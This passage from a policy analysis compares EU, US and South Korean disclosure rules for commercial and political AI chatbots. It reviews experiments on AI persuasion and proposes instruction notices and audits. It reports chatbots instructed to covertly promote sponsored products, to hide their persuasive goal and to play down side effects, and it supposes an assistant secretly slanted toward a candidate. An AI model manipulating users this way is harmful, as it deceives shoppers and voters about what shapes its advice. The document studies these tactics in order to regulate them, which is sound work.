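The retailers' case is strong for the sofa, since a buyer loses nothing by not knowing the wall behind it is artificial. It is weaker for cloned models, because shoppers look at a model partly to see how the clothes fit. A test based on the seller's intentions would also be hard to enforce, as a regulator rarely has evidence of what an advertiser meant. The worry about implied truth is reasonable, but it applies just as much to political labels. The law firm Lewis Silkin raises the same worry about scams. Fraudsters who make fake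 videos of the financial journalist Martin Lewis will not label them, and some viewers may trust the videos more because they have no label.

In the final guidelines, the Commission refused a general exemption and confirmed that intent doesn't matter. It kept realistic invented people in the definition and added no exception for people who consent to a digital copy of themselves. A retailer that shows clothes on a lifelike digital copy of a person will therefore probably have to label the picture.

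The final guidelines allow what EuroCommerce wanted in its sofa example. The European Commission's (2026) May draft let advertisers extend a background without a label, and the final version also lets them replace one for aesthetic reasons or arrange existing products in a new composition. The draft denied the lighter regime to content with a "primarily" commercial purpose, while the final version denies it only to "exclusively" commercial content, which leaves more room for advertisements that tell a story. But the Commission also added the example of a product that looks better than it is, which clearly matters for fashion and food. The European Outdoor Group, a trade body, says in *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* that the final text largely keeps to the draft.

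### The EU's rules on political advertising

A separate EU law, Regulation 2024/900, applies only to political advertising, whether a person or an AI made it. Each advertisement must carry a notice identifying it as political and naming the sponsor and, where relevant, the election or law it concerns. People must also be able to find out how much the sponsor paid and whether the advertisement was aimed at particular groups. To target these advertisements online, advertisers may use personal data only if they collected it from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or health.

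Messages from political actors fall outside the regulation if they are purely private or purely commercial. A candidate who owns a bakery, for example, needs no political notice to advertise its bread. This narrow exclusion does not cover companies' political messages, such as an oil company's advertisement against a carbon tax.

The candidate's chatbot probably counts as political advertising, since it speaks for a political actor. It is less clear how the notice would work in a conversation, because lawmakers mainly had in mind advertisements that a publisher shows to many people, whereas a chatbot writes a new message for each voter. The most likely solution seems to be one notice at the top of the chat. The regulation does not cover the paid health chatbot, because its purpose is to sell tablets.

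Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU before the regulation took full effect in October 2025, and both blamed its requirements. Parties therefore lost two of the main ways to advertise online, while supplement sellers kept them. A party can run a chatbot on its own website without either company, but it needs a way to bring voters there.

### American state laws and South Korea

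Of the AI transparency rules, state laws on election deepfakes come closest to covering politics and leaving out commerce. More than half of US states have such laws. Texas and Minnesota ban some deepfakes in the period before an election, and other states require a label. In Florida, a political advertisement needs a disclaimer if it uses AI to show a real person doing something that never happened and its maker wants to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. Wisconsin requires campaign committees to add the words "Contains content generated by AI" to any advertisement with AI-made audio or video, whether or not the message is hostile. Courts have blocked some state laws of this kind, at least for the people who challenged them.

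These laws mostly concern fake images, voices and video. The Wisconsin rule does not apply to a chatbot that argues with voters in text, however many it reaches.

New York has different disclosure rules for political and commercial content. Since 2024, political messages containing a deceptive fake have needed a notice that they have been manipulated. Since June 2026, commercial advertisers have had to disclose synthetic performers, meaning AI-made humans who are not recognisable as any real person. Advertisers face a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The advertising law exempts audio advertisements and applies only to advertisers who know that the performer is synthetic. It covers a video in which an invented woman praises a sleep tablet, but not a campaign video with an invented pensioner, because the campaign isn't selling anything.

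California's bot law, in force since July 2019, applies the same rule to sales and elections. It forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation, if the aim is to bring about a purchase or influence a vote in an election. An operator that clearly discloses the bot does not break the law. Because the operator must intend to mislead people about both the bot's identity and the content, a chatbot that posed as a doctor while giving accurate advice might not break it. A bot that campaigned secretly against a bill in the legislature would not break it either, since no election would be involved. Maine, by contrast, passed a rule in 2025 that covers only commerce. It requires businesses to tell consumers about a chatbot that they might mistake for a person, but there is no matching rule for campaigns.

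South Korea has acted on both political and commercial content. Since January 2024, its election law has banned deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, with prison terms of up to seven years. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a service relies on generative AI, and to label its output. In December 2025 the government also announced plans for compulsory labels on AI-made advertisements, with platforms sharing responsibility for them, after a wave of videos in which fake experts and celebrities promoted food and medical products. These videos advertised the same kind of product that the paid health chatbot sells, but the plan covered pictures and videos, not conversations.

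### The two chatbots under each rule

The table is based on the assumptions that the health chatbot recommends a tablet because the tablet's maker pays, that the candidate's chatbot belongs to an election campaign, and that both answer mostly in text.

| Rule | Paid health chatbot | Candidate's chatbot | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, notice that a chatbot is an AI | Yes, probably with reminders | Yes | An AI is speaking |
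| EU, machine-readable marks | Yes | Yes | Nothing without special software |
| EU, deepfake label | Only if it shows one, such as a fake doctor | Only if it shows one, such as a fake speech | AI made the image, sound or video |
| EU, label on public-interest text | No, one person sees each reply | No, one person sees each reply | Nothing |
| EU, political advertising regulation | No | Probably | Who the sponsor is |
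| US states, election deepfake laws | No | Usually only for fake images, sound or video | AI made or altered the content |
| New York, synthetic performers | Only if it shows an invented person in an advertisement | No | The person is not real |
| California, bot law | Only if it hides what it is in order to deceive | Only if it hides what it is in order to deceive | An AI is speaking |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes | Yes | An AI is speaking |
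| EU and US consumer law on paid recommendations | Yes, in most cases | No | Who paid |

In the EU, users of the health chatbot and the candidate's chatbot should get roughly equal information, although it comes from different laws. Users of the health chatbot should learn that it is an AI and, through consumer law, that the tablet's maker paid for the recommendation. Users of the candidate's chatbot should learn that it is an AI and who runs it. In the US, shoppers rely mainly on the FTC's rules about hidden payments. American voters can usually see who is behind a campaign's own website, because federal campaigns must identify themselves there, but they have less protection against a chatbot that hides its sponsor.

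Neither the shopper nor the voter learns that the advice is slanted. The health chatbot can disclose that it is an AI, disclose the payment and still leave out the grogginess. In its *Contribution to the European Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), the think tank Interface objected that an AI label does not show whether content is accurate or manipulative. A harmless picture of a sofa and a misleading deepfake can carry the same label.

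Two other EU rules come closer to addressing slanted content. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain the main factors that decide what their recommender systems show people. Such an explanation could reveal that payment affects a ranking, but not that a chatbot had praised one novel and hedged about four others. The European Commission also treats recommender systems as separate from the systems that talk to users.

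Article 5 of the AI Act goes further than requiring a notice. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this changes the decision and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban doesn't distinguish between buying and voting, so it fits the view that the method and the stakes matter more than the domain. But the threshold of significant harm would exclude the e-book chatbot and probably most everyday selling. A chatbot that talked people into ruinous loans might reach it, but the harm to a misled voter is harder to show.

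If the owner of a popular assistant secretly made it favour a candidate, the political advertising regulation could apply, though American law probably would not. Nobody pays the owner, but the regulation's definition of political advertising includes messages that an organisation produces through its own activities, so the owner might count as the sponsor of its own advertising. A regulator would have to prove that the owner had designed the answers to influence the election.

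## Whether disclosure reduces the influence, and what else could

A notice can disclose that an AI made a message, that someone paid for it, or that the adviser has instructions to favour one side. AI transparency rules mostly require notices about AI, consumer law often requires notices about payment, and no law clearly requires notices about an adviser's instructions. The experiments suggest that lawmakers have these priorities backwards. Notices about AI did not reduce a message's influence, and a notice about payment reduced it little if at all, but disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved its effect.

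### "An AI made this"

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The AI label made no measurable difference to this effect, and the results make a change of more than about two points in either direction unlikely. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

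The researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm views, used arguments based on evidence and expert opinion, and corrected factual errors in the messages. They suggest that readers may find evidence credible no matter who presents it, and that labels might have more effect on emotional or personal appeals.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a later experiment that tested the label on a chatbot. In July 2026, the week before the EU's notice for chatbots became compulsory, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw the EU's label for AI-generated content on a card before the chat and in a banner during it. The chatbot moved opinion by 13.1 points in that group and by 12.6 points in the group without a label. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it, but at least 98% of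 people in every group knew that they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information.

A notice that a chatbot is an AI could matter more to someone who would otherwise mistake it for a person, but the notice might also increase the chatbot's influence. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the person's starting view. People argued less with a partner they took for an AI and were persuaded more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

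Not every study agrees. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues on conspiracy beliefs, in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. People may argue back about a belief they care about, whoever challenges it, but let a remark about exercise pass. If Tomaino's result holds more widely, it applies where the EU's notice is most informative, such as when customers might mistake a help desk chatbot for an employee. Customers who learn that it is a chatbot may then argue back less. The notice would still protect them from a chatbot that poses as a doctor, which is a good reason for it but has little to do with reducing persuasion.

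### "Someone paid for this"

In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned one group of shoppers that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". In this group 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to the same persuading chatbot without a warning or labels. When shoppers were asked which books the system had favoured, the average detection score rose from 17.9% to 35.1% with the warning and labels, so most people still failed to identify the promoted books.

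The 5.7-point difference could be due to chance, but the experiment could not rule out a useful effect. The researchers had planned the sample size to detect effects of about ten points. Judging by the margins of error for the two groups, the true result could be anything from a fall of about 12 points, almost a third of the chatbot's advantage over an ordinary search page, to a rise of about one. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart, in separate studies, so differences between the people who signed up could have hidden or exaggerated the effect.

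Salvi and colleagues think that shoppers took the label as a fact about the book and did not apply it to what the chatbot told them. They point out that when they explained the experiment's full purpose afterwards, the share of people who kept their book fell by five percentage points in the labelled group, about as much as in the groups that had seen no labels. This suggests that the explanation was still news to the labelled group. But they also described the experiment as a study of manipulation, and that word alone could have put people off their choice. The detection score may also have been low because people who had just read that the chatbot would promote certain books did not think of this as bias.

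Even with the labels, the chatbots praised sponsored books and hedged about the others as much as before, and they sometimes presented the sponsorship itself as a sign that a book was good or relevant. The labels marked the sponsored books, so they did not expose the most effective tactics, caveats and flat descriptions, which the chatbots used on the unsponsored ones.

### "This adviser is slanted"

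Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group a card with the AI label and the chatbot's instructions. The card quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method of using facts and evidence, and the instruction to hide its goal. The chatbot then moved opinion by 6.3 points, half as much as without any notice, and the estimated effect was smaller for all 60 policies.

People in this group reported arguing back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. That fits Tomaino's finding that people are easier to persuade when they don't argue. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured arguing only after opinions had changed, so they cannot show that it caused the difference. People in this group also wrote slightly more messages than those without a notice, so the effect did not come from people leaving early. In a real campaign, though, people could refuse to start the conversation.

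Knowing who was behind the message did not stop the chatbot from influencing people. Everyone in the experiment had learned that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, much as the EU's political advertising notice would have told them, and the chatbot still moved people by nearly 13 points. The e-book shoppers also knew that the chatbot was promoting some books. Seeing how the chatbot had been told to work seems to have helped, but the card contained several pieces of information, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. An operator could also make the card much less damaging by deleting any instruction to hide a goal and having the chatbot argue openly.

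A smaller effect also does not necessarily mean less manipulation. If the chatbot's claims are accurate, a voter who discounts them loses some good evidence. The notice would likewise make a health service's chatbot less persuasive when it explained vaccines. The researchers found that the notice also made people think worse of the campaign's methods. They did not test whether it helped people separate strong claims from weak ones, which is what a voter would need.

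No experiment has tested a notice of this kind on shoppers. For the health chatbot, it might read: "The maker of this tablet pays us, and this assistant has instructions to recommend it and play down its side effects." Few companies would publish that willingly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the honesty of such a notice depends on the operator who writes it, and they want it to be binding and open to audit.

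### Side effects of labels

Some evidence supports the advertising industry's worry that labels make unlabelled fakes look genuine. Shek's *Beyond Simple Labelling*, a paper for an international network of advertising self-regulators, cites a 2020 study in which Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines. People then found the false headlines without warnings more believable. The effect may be weaker for AI labels because, unlike those warnings, they don't mean that something is false.

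The risk that a missing label reassures people probably depends on the format. In the chatbot experiment, 29.5% of people who had seen no label remembered seeing one, so its absence can hardly have reassured them. Readers of Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled messages were far less sure who had written them, with 39% crediting a human and 31% an AI. A missing label could lead such readers to assume a human wrote the message, which would most help scammers and foreign influence groups, since they won't label their fakes.

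Labels can also damage trust in honest content. Altay and Gilardi found in 2023 that people distrusted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. But Shek cites a survey by Yahoo, which sells advertising, that found noticing an AI disclosure made people trust an advertisement more. A label can lower a message's credibility without making it less persuasive, because ratings of a political message's quality don't reliably predict how far it changes minds, according to Gallegos and colleagues.

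The industry's other worry, disclosure fatigue, has less evidence behind it, and EASA's *Gen AI disclosure* (2026) offers no data for it. Fatigue is still plausible, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that even their more effective notice might weaken with repetition. But if people notice a label and the content influences them just as much, the label has little effect to lose. Fatigue is a better argument for reserving prominent notices for cases where they help, such as a chatbot instructed to persuade.

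### Keeping the sponsor out of the answer

Salvi and colleagues suggest separating the part of a system that recommends products from the company's commercial aims. In the simplest version, the model that talks to the customer would have no access to the list of sponsors, and a separate program would place advertisements beside its answers.

In their own experiment, leaving out the instructions to persuade, while still showing the sponsored book first, removed about 34 of the 39 points by which the persuading chatbot beat the search page. The warning and labels removed about six.

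A company could still get round the separation by choosing which products reach the model, supplying flattering descriptions of some of them, or training the model to favour its partners' products. A shop's own assistant is a harder case, because the shop profits from everything it sells and the assistant isn't an independent adviser in the first place. The shop could at least keep its profit margins out of the assistant's instructions.

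### Auditing the instructions

Customers can't check whether a company has kept its promise, so Salvi and colleagues also propose independent audits of the instructions and behaviour of shopping assistants. Reading the e-book chatbot's instructions would have exposed it immediately, because they included the order to promote sponsored books.

It would not expose a model whose preferences came from training, or a second model that chose the most persuasive of several drafts, as in the British political experiments. Auditors would therefore also have to test what the system does. They could ask for the same kind of novel several hundred times, change which publisher was paying, and compare the answers. This would reveal a pattern like the e-book chatbots' uneven descriptions, which might look innocent in a single conversation.

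The method would work for politics too. An auditor could ask an assistant the same questions about two candidates and compare what its answers left out. Reading a random sample of users' conversations would be much less efficient, because an assistant may seldom have an opportunity to bring up the subject it is slanted on, as Velez and colleagues found with basic income.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

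Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, and the ban does not depend on the user noticing anything. A companion rule bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation when this is likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break either rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

If the health chatbot invents a midnight deadline and a man wastes money on a packet of tablets, his loss is too small for the ban to apply. A regulator would have a better case if the chatbot hid the fact that the tablets cause grogginess from someone who drives to work at dawn. The law firm Goodwin (2025) counts chatbots among the consumer tools that mostly face minimal obligations under the Act.

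Small losses to many people might still together fall under the ban, which covers harm to a group as well as to the person whose decision changed. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, regulators should consider the scale of the harm, how vulnerable the victims are and whether they can undo it. Steering 388 people in a thousand into loans that each cost $500 too much could plausibly be prohibited.

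Because the harm can fall on other people, the ban could also apply to politics, where the public bears the loss. But a regulator would have to show that the chatbot had changed votes and that the result was harmful, and a public authority can hardly classify one party's victory as harm. Lies about voting itself are easier to deal with, because people who are given the wrong polling day lose their votes whichever party they support.

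### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would go further for commerce. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply a year after the law enters into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of experts' comments, cite a timetable under which the law would fully bind companies by 2030 at the latest.

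Article 10 of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whether or not they cause significant harm. In some cross-border cases, the Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The proposal also lists ten design tricks that would always be illegal, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note that the Act would write into law the Commission's view that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision, which would make companion apps' manipulative farewells harder to defend legally.

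The rule closest to the e-book experiment is Article 26, which covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), users could let such an agent buy without asking them. But if a seller pays the agent's provider, or the provider has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's approval for that purchase. For example, a woman who lets an agent reorder her sleep tablets would be told of any payment from the tablet maker before the agent bought them.

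On its own, that notice might change few purchases, since most e-book shoppers who knew about the sponsorship still chose a sponsored book. The incentive it gives companies may matter more. An agent funded by subscriptions could buy without interrupting its user, while one funded by commissions would have to ask first, which makes it less convenient. The rule has two large gaps. It covers only agents that make purchases, so a chatbot that just recommends a tablet would probably fall under the general ban on manipulation instead. It also leaves out financial services, where a single steered decision can cost the most.

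Critics disagree about whether the proposal does too much or too little. Peters (2026), writing for a technology trade association in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, argues that it duplicates current law. Christoph Busch, a law professor, argues in effect that it fills gaps, because neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act covers AI shopping agents. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that users would still have to protect themselves from addictive features, including some AI interactions. Companies would have to let users turn these features off, but the Commission rejected having them off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models.

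A policy brief from DSA Observatory (2026), a project that studies EU platform law, proposed a broader duty, under which a company would breach professional diligence if it exploited its advantage over customers in knowledge and control. A regulator could then act against a chatbot that played down the merits of every rival product, without having to find a false statement or a user who had noticed the bias.

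### Which measures could cover politics

The Digital Fairness Act covers only how businesses act towards consumers, so it would not apply to a campaign's chatbot. Separating advice from sponsorship suits a general assistant, whose owner could keep political preferences out of its answers just as it keeps advertisers out, but not a campaign's chatbot, which exists to win votes. Article 5 of the AI Act applies to both political and commercial content, but its harm threshold means it would rarely provide a remedy for either.

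Compulsory audits and notices about a chatbot's instructions could cover both political and commercial content in Europe. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's political advertising regulation as a model, because it already requires an explanation of how advertisers choose their targets. They say the regulation does not govern chatbots, although its definition of political advertising seems wide enough to include a chatbot that a party runs. EU lawmakers could make the coverage clear by adding chatbots and their instructions to the notice the regulation requires.

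In the United States, a state could probably require a sales chatbot to disclose that it has instructions to favour a sponsor's product, if the notice was short and factual. Requiring the same notice on a campaign's chatbot would face strict scrutiny, as Montana's AI label requirement did, and so would requiring an audit of how an assistant answers political questions. AI companies could still adopt either measure voluntarily, by refusing to run a campaign's chatbot unless it shows voters its instructions, or by publishing the results of outside tests for political bias.
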